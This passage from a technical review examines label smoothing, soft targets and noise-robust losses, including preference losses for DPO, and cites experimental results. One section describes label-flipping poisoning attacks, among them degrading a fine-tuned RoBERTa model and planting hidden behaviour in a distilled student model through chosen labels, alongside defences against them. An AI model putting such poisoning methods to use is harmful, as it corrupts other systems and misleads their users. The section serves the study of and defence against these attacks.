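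None of these remedies helps against errors that the teachers share. If annotators label most distant huskies "wolf", most of these images will be mislabelled in both halves of the data, and teachers trained separately on each half will agree on the wrong label. The same can happen when a weaker language model labels the training data for a stronger one. Agreement between teachers is good evidence against random errors in individual labels, but not against consistent labelling mistakes.

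## When do soft targets fail or make things worse?

Soft targets help only if a network can learn the true class from similar examples. They fail when most of those examples have the wrong label, whether by chance, through a shared mistake or because an attacker chose the errors. Heavy random noise also shrinks the benefit of label smoothing, and targets more extreme than one-hot can then give higher accuracy. Even when smoothing raises accuracy, it can make a network's confidence scores less reliable and its mistakes harder to detect.

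### Heavy noise and negative smoothing

When many labels are wrong, the average target is already soft, and smoothing softens it further. *To Smooth or Not?* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes making α negative at high noise rates. With three classes and α = −0.3, the smoothing formula gives the recorded class 1.2 and each of the others −0.1. These entries still add to 1, but they are no longer probabilities, and the loss falls when the network lowers the probability of a class that was not recorded.

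For two classes, they derive a rule for the best smoothing rate:

α = (r* − 2e) / (1 − 2e)

Here e is the noise rate and r* is the smoothing rate that works best on clean labels. As calculated earlier, the true class's margin in the average target is (1 − 2e)(1 − α) when smoothing is applied to noisy labels. The rule comes from setting this equal to 1 − r*, the margin on clean labels with the best smoothing.

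Suppose the best smoothing rate on clean labels, r*, is 0.2. With 5% of the labels wrong, the best rate is α = 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, so a little smoothing is still best. With 20% wrong, α = −0.2/0.6 = −0.33, which gives the recorded class a target of 1.17 and the other class −0.17. The average target for the true class is 0.90 in both cases. The best rate is negative when the fraction of wrong labels, e, exceeds r*/2, which is 10% here. If one-hot targets are best on clean labels, r* is 0, so the best rate is negative whenever there is label noise, and the rule amounts to backward loss correction.

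But the rule is based only on average targets, and smoothing seems to help mainly by discouraging memorisation, whereas negative smoothing encourages it. Wei and colleagues bound the gap between the average training loss and the expected loss on new data. In this bound, the term that depends on the network's flexibility has a factor of 2 for any positive α, but 2 − 2α for a negative one. The factor is 14 at α = −6, a value they tested.

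The rule worked best on AG News, a dataset of news articles on four topics. With K classes and symmetric noise, 2e in the rule becomes Ke/(K − 1). One-hot targets did best on the clean labels, so r* is 0. The table shows test accuracy.

| Symmetric noise | α = 0.2 | One-hot | Rate from the rule | α = −1.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% (α = 0) | 72.4% |
| 10% | 87.0% | 87.8% | 88.0% (α = −0.15) | 74.8% |
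| 20% | 85.7% | 86.8% | 87.8% (α = −0.36) | 78.3% |
| 30% | 83.5% | 85.2% | 87.2% (α = −0.67) | 82.5% |
| 40% | 81.0% | 82.4% | 86.4% (α = −1.14) | 86.4% |

With 40% of the labels wrong, accuracy under the rule stayed within two points of its level with clean labels, while one-hot training lost almost six points. Positive smoothing lowered accuracy in every row. But a negative smoothing rate that is too strong for the noise does much more harm than a positive rate. At 10% noise, the rate that suits 40% noise lowered accuracy by 13 points, so anyone using the rule needs a good estimate of the noise rate.

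The results on photographs are less clear. Wei and colleagues trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR with positive smoothing rates from 0.4 to 0.8 and negative rates from −0.4 to −6. Their pair noise gives some examples the label of the next class on the list.

| Dataset and noise | One-hot | Best positive rate | Best negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 91.44% | 93.05% | 93.55% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 20% | 85.08% | 88.88% | 88.94% |
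| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 40% | 80.42% | 82.11% | 84.52% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 60% | 75.34% | 74.21% | 77.42% |
| CIFAR-10, pair, 20% | 88.32% | 90.49% | 89.70% |
| CIFAR-10, pair, 30% | 86.27% | 87.90% | 88.33% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric, 40% | 48.03% | 54.26% | 58.35% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric, 60% | 38.11% | 41.57% | 46.46% |

Positive smoothing did worse than one-hot training in only one setting, CIFAR-10 with 60% noise, and only by about a point. In that setting, its best accuracy during training was higher, at 75.0% against 74.0% for one-hot training. On CIFAR-100 with the same noise rate, positive smoothing gained more than three points. So there is good evidence that negative smoothing rates overtake positive ones as symmetric noise increases, but only weak evidence that positive smoothing does harm on CIFAR.

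Negative smoothing had no clear advantage under pair noise. It did worse at 20% noise, and its small lead at 30% was not statistically significant. An exact correction for pair noise would put the negative weight on the one class involved in the confusion, while negative smoothing spreads it over all nine other classes.

Part of the gain from negative smoothing rates may come from a different training schedule. On CIFAR, networks trained with these rates needed a warm-up of 120 epochs with one-hot targets, followed by 100 epochs at a very low learning rate. Without the warm-up, the network became overconfident before it had learned much. On CIFAR-10 with 20% pair noise, α = −0.4 reached 19.7% accuracy without the warm-up and 89.6% with it. The table above shows the result from the better schedule for each smoothing rate, but Wei and colleagues don't compare the two schedules for one-hot training.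 On clean CIFAR-10, even α = −6 beat one-hot training by 1.7 points, although there was no added label noise to correct.

Methods that treat each example separately did much better than either kind of smoothing. Liu and colleagues' early-learning regularisation keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each photo and penalises later predictions that differ from it. At 60% symmetric noise, it reached 88.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 60.49% on CIFAR-100. In the same comparison, negative smoothing reached 77.82% and 46.58%.

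### When most similar examples have the wrong label

No smoothing rate can recover the true class where a wrong label outnumbers the right one, and a moderate overall noise rate can hide such cases. Take 1,000 husky photos. Annotators label 5% of the 900 ordinary ones "wolf", but also 70% of the 100 photos taken in snow, so the overall noise rate is 11.5%. If the network gives all the snow photos the same prediction, these are the average targets it learns from:

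| Targets for the snow photos | Husky | Wolf | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| Negative smoothing, α = −0.21 | 0.29 | 0.78 | −0.07 |

The last row uses the rate the rule gives for 11.5% symmetric noise when r* is 0. Smoothing slightly lowers the network's confidence in the wrong answer, and negative smoothing raises it.

Wrong labels can also reach a majority by chance in small groups of similar examples. For two classes, Liu uses a bound in which the chance that at least half the labels are wrong, among l similar examples with noise rate e, is at most exp(−2l(1/2 − e)²). To push the bound below 1%, a group needs 26 examples at 20% noise, 231 at 40% and 922 at 45%. The bound can overestimate the risk, so smaller groups are often safe. But Liu also points out that rare examples may have higher noise rates because people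 find them harder to recognise, so the smallest groups may also have the least reliable labels.

A milder problem arises when the noise rate differs between classes. Suppose 10% of wolves are labelled as huskies and 30% of huskies are labelled as wolves. The average one-hot target gives the true class a lead of 0.80 for wolves and 0.40 for huskies. Smoothing multiplies both leads by the same factor, 1 − α, so no single smoothing rate can make them equal. Wei and colleagues show that a smoothing rate chosen for the cleaner class leaves the network biased towards that class.

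The location of the errors also matters. *BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a small three-class dataset. Random errors are scattered among correct labels, which gradually guide the classifier to the right boundary. Errors near the boundary can shift it but don't ruin learning completely. Errors clustered deep inside a class do the most damage, because the classifier learns a separate region for them. Soft targets offer little protection there, because the wrong label is the common one in that region.

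### Wrong labels chosen by an attacker

In a label-flipping attack, someone deliberately changes training labels but leaves the inputs alone. This is a realistic threat when strangers supply the labels. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that an attacker who chooses which labels to change can do more damage than random flips. In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They changed the labels of the most influential training reviews, and test accuracy fell further as they changed more.

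Smoothing discourages a network from memorising exceptions, but an attacker can choose errors that don't look like exceptions. Zhang and colleagues built such errors into the labels of CIFAR-10. Networks usually fit correct labels first, but here they fitted the wrong ones first, and after a few epochs the wrong labels had lower losses than the correct ones. The attack greatly reduced the accuracy of 11 methods designed for noisy labels. It should especially harm methods that use the network's early predictions as soft targets, since those predictions would already contain the attacker's labels.

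In *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, Dawson and Polikar (2021) tested soft targets of this kind against hostile annotators. Each simulated annotator was a network trained on a small part of the data, and it labelled a different share of the remaining images. The honest ones gave their best guess, which was wrong for about 8% of handwritten digits and 9% of house numbers. The hostile ones gave their second-best guess, so their labels usually named the class most easily confused with the right one. Dawson and Polikar increased the hostile share either by having one hostile annotator label very many images or by adding more hostile annotators.

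Both attacks defeated the three leading methods they were tested on. One, SEAL, averages a network's predictions for each example over the course of training and uses the averages as soft targets in the next round. This removes errors that the network fits late or inconsistently. But if hostile annotators make the same plausible mistake in enough labels, the averages contain that mistake too. Distillation has a similar weakness. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) shows that an attacker can plant hidden behaviour in a student model by controlling the labels it learns from.

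The defences use information that a soft target lacks. Dawson and Polikar record who labelled each image. They train a model of each annotator to estimate how that annotator would have labelled all the other images, then combine the estimates into one label per image. The other annotators' estimated labels can then outweigh the labels that a few hostile annotators gave. Bal and colleagues instead train against a simulated attacker. In every round, the attacker flips some of the labels that most affect the decision boundary, and the classifier adjusts until it depends less on any single label.

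*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) aims to guarantee that a prediction would stay the same if an attacker had changed up to a given number of labels. Randomised smoothing, which is unrelated to label smoothing, adds random changes to the training labels and predicts the class that wins most often across them.

### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

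A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with a confidence of 0.80 are right about 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups. On CIFAR-100, Lukasik and colleagues measured an error of 0.111 with one-hot targets. Label smoothing with α = 0.1 barely changed the error (0.108), but α = 0.2 raised it to 0.156, an average gap of almost 16 percentage points.

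The likely reason is that smoothing and label noise both lower confidence. If a network trained on 100 classes with 20% symmetric noise averages the labels of similar photos, it could classify a group of clear photos correctly every time, yet its confidence on them would be 0.80 with one-hot targets, 0.72 with α = 0.1 and 0.64 with α = 0.2. A network that memorises labels is instead overconfident, because it is nearly certain even when it is wrong. Some smoothing can offset this, but too much can make the network underconfident.

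Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, raise a more general objection to label smoothing. With clean one-hot targets, expected cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true class probabilities, but with smoothed targets it is not. They therefore keep the targets one-hot and smooth the predictions. For each training example, they use the network's features to find the ten nearest other examples, and they penalise differences between neighbours' predicted probabilities.

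Averaging two neighbours' confidences doesn't always improve calibration. Suppose a network classifies two photos as huskies, with a 95% chance of being right about one and a 75% chance for the other. Averaging helps only if the errors in the two stated confidences typically differ by more than 0.20. It can't remove an error that both share, such as general overconfidence. Temperature scaling can correct that separately by dividing all the logits by one number chosen on held-out data. If the held-out labels are noisy too, however, it adjusts the confidence to match the noisy labels.

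Horowitz and Gal compared their method with ordinary cross-entropy training in 11 settings with images, text and tables. Their method lowered test cross-entropy in all 11 and raised accuracy in nine. With noisy labels, it improved calibration but usually not accuracy.

### Rejecting uncertain predictions

Many systems use selective classification, acting on a prediction only when the classifier is confident and sending the rest to a person. This requires only that wrong predictions get lower confidence than correct ones, so the confidence doesn't have to be calibrated. A classifier that is underconfident by the same amount everywhere could still rank its predictions perfectly.

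Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that smoothing consistently worsens this ranking of predictions by confidence. They trained two kinds of network on ImageNet and one to classify every pixel of the street scenes in Cityscapes, changing only the smoothing rate between runs. Smoothing sometimes lowered the error rate over all predictions, but the advantage disappeared once the least confident predictions were rejected. With an error limit of 1% on accepted ImageNet predictions, the smoothed networks could accept almost none. In one street scene, an ordinary and a smoothed network both mistook part of the pavement for road, but only the smoothed one did so with high confidence.

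The ranking got even worse when the researchers added unfamiliar images. They combined 40,000 ImageNet photos with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes and accepted the most confident tenth of the predictions, about 9,100 images.

| Smoothing rate | Wrong among accepted photos | Wrong among accepted sketches | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% | 5.2% |
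| 0.2 | 3.3% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% | 10.0% |

At α = 0.1, a common setting, the system accepted almost three times as many errors as it did without smoothing. It also accepted more sketches, which the network had not been trained on and classified less accurately.

This happens because smoothing reduces the network's confidence most where the network is most likely to be right. Smoothing adds α(1 − P) − α/K to the gradient on the top logit, where P is the chance that the prediction is wrong, and this term is largest when P is smallest. In the earlier husky example, smoothing made a correct label lower the husky logit instead of raising it, and made a wrong label lower it less.

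Xia and colleagues trained on the datasets' original labels. Adding label noise should weaken the effect, because some labels would then contradict correct predictions, but would not remove it as long as most labels are right.

A simple way to repair the ranking is to divide the logits by a measure of their overall size and rank predictions by the largest resulting logit. In a smoothed network, wrong predictions tend to have a larger top logit than correct predictions with the same probability, so the division moves errors down the list. This greatly improved the ranking for smoothed networks and made little difference for ordinary ones. The method has one setting to tune on held-out examples, which again should have reliable labels.

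### Adapting the smoothing to each example

A fixed smoothing rate softens the label of a clear husky as much as that of a doubtful one, so many researchers have tried to vary the rate. Yang, Liu and colleagues review several such schemes in *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025), and the schemes differ in where they smooth more. One smooths most where the network's prediction is confident, while another argument is that smoothing should be greatest near the boundary between classes. The first approach would suit a clear husky labelled "wolf", and the second would suit a husky that looks like a wolf.

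Yang and colleagues try to avoid the choice by using variational learning, which trains a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. For logistic regression, they prove that each training step is equivalent to an ordinary step with a shifted label. With σ for the function that turns a two-class logit f into a probability, the shift added to the label is

σ(average f) − average of σ(f)

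where the averages are over the plausible weights. If f averages 2 with a variance of 1, the first term is 0.881 and the second is 0.845, so the shift is 0.036. If f averages 5, the shift is only 0.004. Examples that the network is sure of therefore keep nearly their original labels.

Unlike ordinary smoothing, this shifts both labels towards the class that the network already favours. At an average f of 2, a label of 0 becomes 0.036 and a label of 1 becomes 1.036, which is more extreme than one-hot. A label that contradicts the prediction then pulls with a strength of 0.845 instead of 0.881, and one that agrees with it pulls with 0.155 instead of 0.119. One wrong label cancels 5.4 correct ones, compared with 7.4 in ordinary training. For neural networks the equivalence is only approximate, and the shift has a random direction at each step.

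The variational method IVON gave larger shifts to oddly written digits than to typical ones. On CIFAR-100 with 20% pair noise, it scored 9.1 points higher than label smoothing did at its best smoothing rate. It also beat label smoothing under symmetric noise. But variational learning disturbs the network's features as well as its labels, and these comparisons don't separate the two effects.

Its largest gains, of around 50 points, are less convincing. They come from CIFAR-10 with a different noise rate for each class. In one case, the rate rose from 45% in the first class to 90% in the last. Label smoothing scored about 10% there, no better than guessing. Wei and colleagues' one-hot network, also with 34 layers, reached 75% with 60% symmetric noise, so the smoothed networks probably failed to train properly. Yang and colleagues call this noise data-dependent, but every photo within a class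 has the same chance of a wrong label, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method handles errors that depend on the photo.

### Using only labels judged clean

Another approach is to judge which labels are clean before deciding how to use them. Most such methods, including co-teaching, treat labels with a low loss as clean. Training can then smooth only those labels, while the other examples get targets from the network's predictions or no targets at all. When noise rates differ between classes, Wei and colleagues suggest using the examples judged clean only to estimate the bias towards the cleaner class. They keep every label in training and subtract the estimated bias from the loss.

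Both uses depend on the selection, which may discard correctly labelled photos of rare kinds. It may also keep wrong labels that follow a consistent pattern, because these can have a low loss too.

Zhang and colleagues found a partial defence against their own attack. The attacker's labels had lower losses than the correct ones, but a small change to the targets, chosen to increase the loss, raised their losses above those of the correct labels. The researchers' method makes this change before selecting which labels to keep, and treats the remaining examples as unlabelled. It worked much better than existing methods against the attack, and about as well as the method it builds on under symmetric and instance-dependent noise.

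## Do the findings hold for labels given by people and by language models?

The findings hold in part. Label smoothing raises accuracy by about 4 to 5 percentage points on several datasets with human errors, but it barely helps on human-labelled CIFAR-100. People often make the same mistake on similar examples, so a network can learn the mistake as a pattern, and soft targets do not protect against this. Targets built from several people's answers mainly improve a network's confidence and add a little accuracy. Language model training uses methods closely related to smoothing, loss correction and bootstrapping, and these methods have much the same strengths and weaknesses.

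### How human errors differ from injected ones

Wei and colleagues collected three labels from paid workers for each CIFAR-10 training image, and named the resulting label set CIFAR-10N. If one of the three is picked at random for each image, 17–18% of the labels are wrong. Lim and colleagues report that networks trained on such labels were up to 6% less accurate than networks trained on injected noise with the same transition matrix, which gives how often each class is mislabelled as each other class. Since these rates were the same, the difference must come from which images have the wrong labels.

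Most labels in a group of similar images can be wrong even when the overall noise rate is moderate, as in the earlier example of huskies photographed in snow.

To see whether human errors cluster like this, Lim and colleagues trained 1,500 networks on CIFAR-10N. They chose a set of images, half of them with wrong labels, and left a random 30% of the set out of each network's training data. For many of the human errors, networks predicted the wrong label whether or not they had trained on that image, because they had learned the mistake from similar images without having to memorise it. This was much rarer for injected errors, many of which the networks never fitted.

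The human errors that networks learned in this way clustered tightly in the features of the pretrained network CLIP. One cluster consisted of deer labelled "horse", and another of aeroplanes labelled "ship" or "bird". Lim and colleagues note that some of the deer look like moose, for which CIFAR-10 has no class. Smoothing seems to work by reducing the benefit of memorisation, so it can do little about mistakes that the network learns without memorising.

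### Accuracy on datasets with real errors

Wei and colleagues also tested both signs of α on human labels in their paper on negative smoothing. CIFAR-100N is the CIFAR-100 version of CIFAR-10N, and Clothing1M is the online-shop dataset mentioned earlier. The table shows test accuracy at the best smoothing rate of each sign.

| Training labels | One-hot | Forward correction | Positive smoothing | Negative smoothing |
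|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority of three | 87.8% | 88.2% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, one at random | 85.0% | 86.9% | 89.8% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst of three | 77.7% | 79.8% | 82.8% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-100N | 55.5% | 57.0% | 55.8% | 58.6% |
| Clothing1M | 68.9% | 69.8% | 73.4% | 74.2% |

Positive smoothing gained 3.8 to 5.1 points on CIFAR-10N and 4.5 on Clothing1M. In the same researchers' experiments with injected noise, it gained 3.8 points on CIFAR-10 at 20% symmetric noise, so the benefit looks similar for human errors. These gains are probably somewhat too large, because the one-hot and forward-correction results come from a public leaderboard, whose networks may have trained under different conditions, and only smoothing had its rate chosen to give the best score. Smoothing also gained 1.6 points on clean CIFAR-10.

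Positive smoothing gained only 0.3 points on CIFAR-100N, compared with 6.2 on CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise. When people mislabel CIFAR-100 images, they often choose a class from the same superclass, which may explain why spreading the smoothed probability equally over all 100 classes helped so little. Similarity-based targets are a natural alternative, but Wei and colleagues did not include them.

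Negative smoothing was ahead in all five rows, but by less than a point in four of them. According to the theory behind it, its lead should grow with the noise rate, but on CIFAR-10N the lead was 0.4 points with the cleanest labels and 0.2 with the noisiest. Forward correction, which had beaten smoothing on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with injected noise, did worse than smoothing on four of the five human-labelled sets. It uses the same transition matrix for every image, but human errors depend on the image.

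A newer approach softens only the labels that look doubtful. In *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis*, Vedernikov, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used videos of students whom annotators had rated on how engaged they seemed. A vision-language model answered 15 yes-or-no questions about each video, on things like gaze and posture. The researchers first trained a classifier on the videos where the model agreed with the human label, then added the others with soft targets. On the largest dataset, this beat the previous best results in three of six settings, by at most 1.2 points. The vision-language model matched only 45% of the four-level human labels on that dataset's validation videos, so its disagreement is weak evidence that a label is wrong.

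### Targets built from several people's answers

Using vote shares as soft targets gives each image its own target. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgements on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image, and called the resulting dataset CIFAR-10H. They then trained eight kinds of network on these images, with the vote shares as targets, and tested them on the images normally used for training.

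With human targets, average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5%, and cross-entropy on the original labels fell from 0.7 to 0.5. The gains were larger on unfamiliar images. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4% on a test set with animals such as zebras in place of horses.

Part of the benefit could come just from the targets being soft, so Peterson and colleagues compared several kinds of target. They took networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained them further on the human-labelled images. The results below are for VGG, an older image network. Lower is better in both columns.

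| Targets | Cross-entropy on human votes | Cross-entropy on original labels |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| One soft target per class | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Vote shares for each image | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| One vote drawn at random | 0.35 | 0.21 |

Using the same soft target for every image in a class gave over half of the improvement in matching human votes, and the rest required a separate target for each image. One-hot targets made from one person's vote, drawn at random, worked as well as soft targets made from the vote shares, as expected if a soft target has the same effect on average as labels drawn from it. None of the human targets helped the network match the original labels.

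Collecting fifty votes per image is expensive, so Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked each person for probabilities instead in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*. Annotators named the most likely class and its probability, could do the same for a second class, and marked classes that the image definitely did not show. With about six annotators per image, the resulting targets worked about as well as the 51 votes. Networks trained on these targets had a cross-entropy of 1.37 on held-out human votes, compared with 1.33 for the 51 votes and 2.03 for one-hot targets.

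But each answer took 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 for a single vote, so six annotators giving these answers needed 192 seconds per image, while 51 annotators casting single votes needed 92. Most of the extra time may be unnecessary. When Collins and colleagues kept only the two classes each annotator chose and weighted them equally, cross-entropy was 1.30, compared with 1.28 for the full answers. They estimate that collecting this simpler answer from six people would take 77 seconds per image.

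Their control experiments also show that a lower cross-entropy does not prove that a network has learned what people confuse. Random soft targets on the same images reduced the cross-entropy from 2.03 to 1.77, and uniform ones reduced it to 1.60. Most of these images were chosen because people disagreed about them, so any target that lowers a network's confidence on them will improve this score.

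The same problem affects a more recent comparison, *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2026). Singh, Tiwari and colleagues trained small classifiers on fixed features from pretrained networks, with either vote shares or the majority label as targets. They used three datasets on which people often disagree and ran each setting ten times. Divergence here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the classifier's predictions from the human votes.

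| Dataset | Votes per example | Accuracy, majority label | Accuracy, vote shares | Divergence, majority label | Divergence, vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult CIFAR-10H images | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |
| ChaosNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN (how polite is a text?) | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |

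Accuracy rose significantly on ChaosNLI and did not change significantly on the other two datasets. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in divergence of 32%, but that figure is for the image dataset alone. The reductions for the two text datasets are 13% and 16%, and the average across all three is about 20%. Some reduction is unsurprising, because training on vote shares directly minimises this divergence. The comparison also leaves out label smoothing and temperature scaling, and even these would have been harder baselines to beat.

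Better evidence from the same experiments is that the classifiers became more uncertain on the examples where people disagreed. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the spread of the predictions and the spread of the votes rose from 0.13 to 0.28. Lowering confidence equally on every example would not raise this correlation.

### Better labels or softer ones?

Collecting more votes also corrects mistakes, because the new majority can differ from the old label. A gain from training on vote shares may therefore come partly from these corrections. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects by training on three sets of targets: the original ones, one-hot targets for the new majority, and the full soft targets. Comparing the first two sets measures the benefit of relabelling, and comparing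 the last two measures the benefit of soft targets.

The images came from parts of MNIST and Ambiguous-MNIST. A neural network made the Ambiguous-MNIST images by blending two digits, and another network produced their original targets. About six people judged each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit. The majority label from these answers differed from the original label for about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the Ambiguous-MNIST images. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, across three small networks, with the new majority labels taken as correct.

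| Test images | Gain from relabelling | Further gain from soft targets |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, annotators agreed | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| MNIST, annotators disagreed | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Synthetic, annotators agreed | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Synthetic, annotators disagreed | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Relabelling made the larger difference where the original labels were often wrong and people agreed on the right label. Soft targets gave a further gain in every group. The gains on MNIST were small compared with the variation between runs, which was often one or two points. On the images that people disagreed about, soft targets reduced the best network's divergence from the human answers from 1.66 to 0.67 on MNIST and from 0.91 to 0.48 on the synthetic digits.

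Pavlovic and colleagues kept the networks small to prevent memorisation. Their results therefore show what soft targets add when networks memorise little. Larger networks trained on noisier labels could gain more or less from soft targets.

### Disagreement and error

Suppose ten people label a photo, and six choose husky, three wolf and one truck. If the animal could be either a husky or a wolf, and the vote for truck was a misclick, the best target is about (0.67, 0.33, 0). If the three people who chose wolf also made a mistake, because they misread the instructions, the best target is (1, 0, 0). The votes are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the counts alone which target is right.

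*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines a label as an error if the reason for it is invalid, for example carelessness or a misunderstanding. Better training and clearer instructions can reduce errors, but not disagreement over questions that have several reasonable answers. The paper cites an analysis of two datasets of preferences between chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were due to error alone.

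*EVADE* (2025) describes VariErr NLI, a dataset in which annotators explained their labels and then, in a second round, judged whether the explanations supported the labels. A soft target could then use only the labels that pass this check. The method takes more work than voting, and it may miss mistakes that most annotators share.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical model of labelling that separates an item's difficulty from an annotator's bias and from situational noise, among other sources of variation. The model covers tasks with one right answer and tasks where the answer can differ from person to person, and it includes a check of which description fits the data better. These distinctions affect the choice of method. Extra votes average out occasional slips but not a shared bias. Loss correction assumes that each example has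 one true class, so on an ambiguous photo it would remove the legitimate votes for wolf along with the errors.

### When people misjudge their own confidence

Asking annotators for probabilities adds another kind of error, because people often misjudge how sure they should be. In *Learning with Confidence*, de Vries and Thierens (2024) simulated four patterns of misjudgement known from psychology. If an annotator's most likely class has a true probability of 0.80, the stated probability at the strongest distortion they tested would on average be about 0.98 with overprediction, 0.62 with underprediction, 0.94 with a tendency towards extremes and 0.66 with a tendency towards the middle.

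They started from 17 real datasets, mostly outside image recognition, and created uncertainty by hiding some of the information that determined the correct label. They then trained simple classifiers, such as logistic regression and decision trees, on either the distorted soft labels or only the most likely class. Under all four patterns, groups of classifiers trained on soft labels ranked the test examples best, as measured by the area under the ROC curve. This is probably because a consistent distortion changes the probabilities an annotator states but largely preserves which examples the annotator finds doubtful.

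Soft labels did less well when de Vries and Thierens scored how close the predicted probabilities were to the true ones. When the data contained little uncertainty, neither soft nor one-hot labels did clearly better. Random noise in the labels harmed soft-label methods more than consistent distortion did. On data with little uncertainty and a lot of random noise, classifiers trained on the most likely class did as well as those trained on soft labels, or slightly better.

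Annotators can also express doubt without giving a number, which is why Pavlovic and colleagues chose their "unsure" option. Counting it as a half vote instead of a full vote changed the best network's accuracy by only about half a point on the images that people disagreed about. This finding and the result of Collins and colleagues for two equally weighted classes suggest that most of the useful information is in which other classes a person considers possible.

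### Preferences between two answers

In ordinary fine-tuning of a language model, predicting each next word is a classification with one class per vocabulary entry, so label smoothing applies directly. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that smoothing reduced calibration error after fine-tuning on instructions and barely changed accuracy. It helped a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights much more than versions with 3 billion or 1 billion. They did not study wrong labels.

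Preference labels are closer to the subject of label noise. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and records which is better, and a flipped preference is a wrong label with two classes. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, the model's implied probability that the recorded winner is better is

p = σ(βh), with h = ln[π(w)/π₀(w)] − ln[π(l)/π₀(l)]

Here w and l are the recorded winner and loser, π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π₀ is the probability before this training, β is a constant, and σ turns a logit into a probability. With ε for the share of flipped preferences, the standard loss and its two modifications are

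standard DPO: −ln p

smoothed (cDPO): −(1 − ε) ln p − ε ln(1 − p)

corrected (rDPO): [−(1 − ε) ln p + ε ln(1 − p)] / (1 − 2ε)

The smoothed loss is label smoothing with α = 2ε, and the corrected one is backward loss correction. A loss's name does not reliably identify its formula, since *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives the smoothed formula under the name rDPO. The gradient with respect to βh is again the prediction minus the target. For the recorded winner, the target is 1 in the standard loss, 1 − ε in the smoothed loss and (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) in the corrected loss. With ε = 0.2, these targets are 1, 0.80 and 1.33.

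Suppose the model gives the better answer a probability of 0.90. The gradients below are for ε = 0.2. A positive gradient weakens the model's preference for the better answer.

| Loss | Preference recorded correctly | Preference flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| Smoothed | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Corrected | −0.43 | 1.23 |

One flipped preference cancels nine correct ones under the standard loss and about three under the corrected loss. The smoothed loss weakens the pull of the flipped preference, but it also pulls the probability of the correct one back towards 0.80. Over many similar pairs, the corrected targets average 1 and the smoothed targets average 0.68.

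The order reverses for a pair that the model memorises. Under the smoothed loss, the pull stops when βh reaches ln 4 (about 1.4), which limits how far a single preference can move the model. The corrected loss has no such limit and encourages memorisation, as backward correction does with class labels.

A third option follows from a formula in *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025), which gives the probability of the recorded preference as (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). Using the negative logarithm of this probability as the loss is equivalent to forward correction. In the example, the gradients would be −0.07 and 0.21, so one flipped preference again cancels about three correct ones, but both gradients are much smaller in magnitude.

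Experimenters usually test these losses by flipping preferences at random. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), for instance, compares its own method with standard DPO, cDPO, rDPO and another robust method when 0%, 20% and 40% of preferences are flipped. Such tests favour both modifications, because random flips match the assumption behind the corrected loss and the experimenters know the flip rate. In practice, someone has to estimate that rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that values of ε from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real preference data. The corrected loss becomes unstable well before ε reaches 0.5, where its denominator is zero. At ε = 0.4, the corrected gradients in the example would be −2.1 and 2.9, which are large, have opposite signs and cancel only on average.

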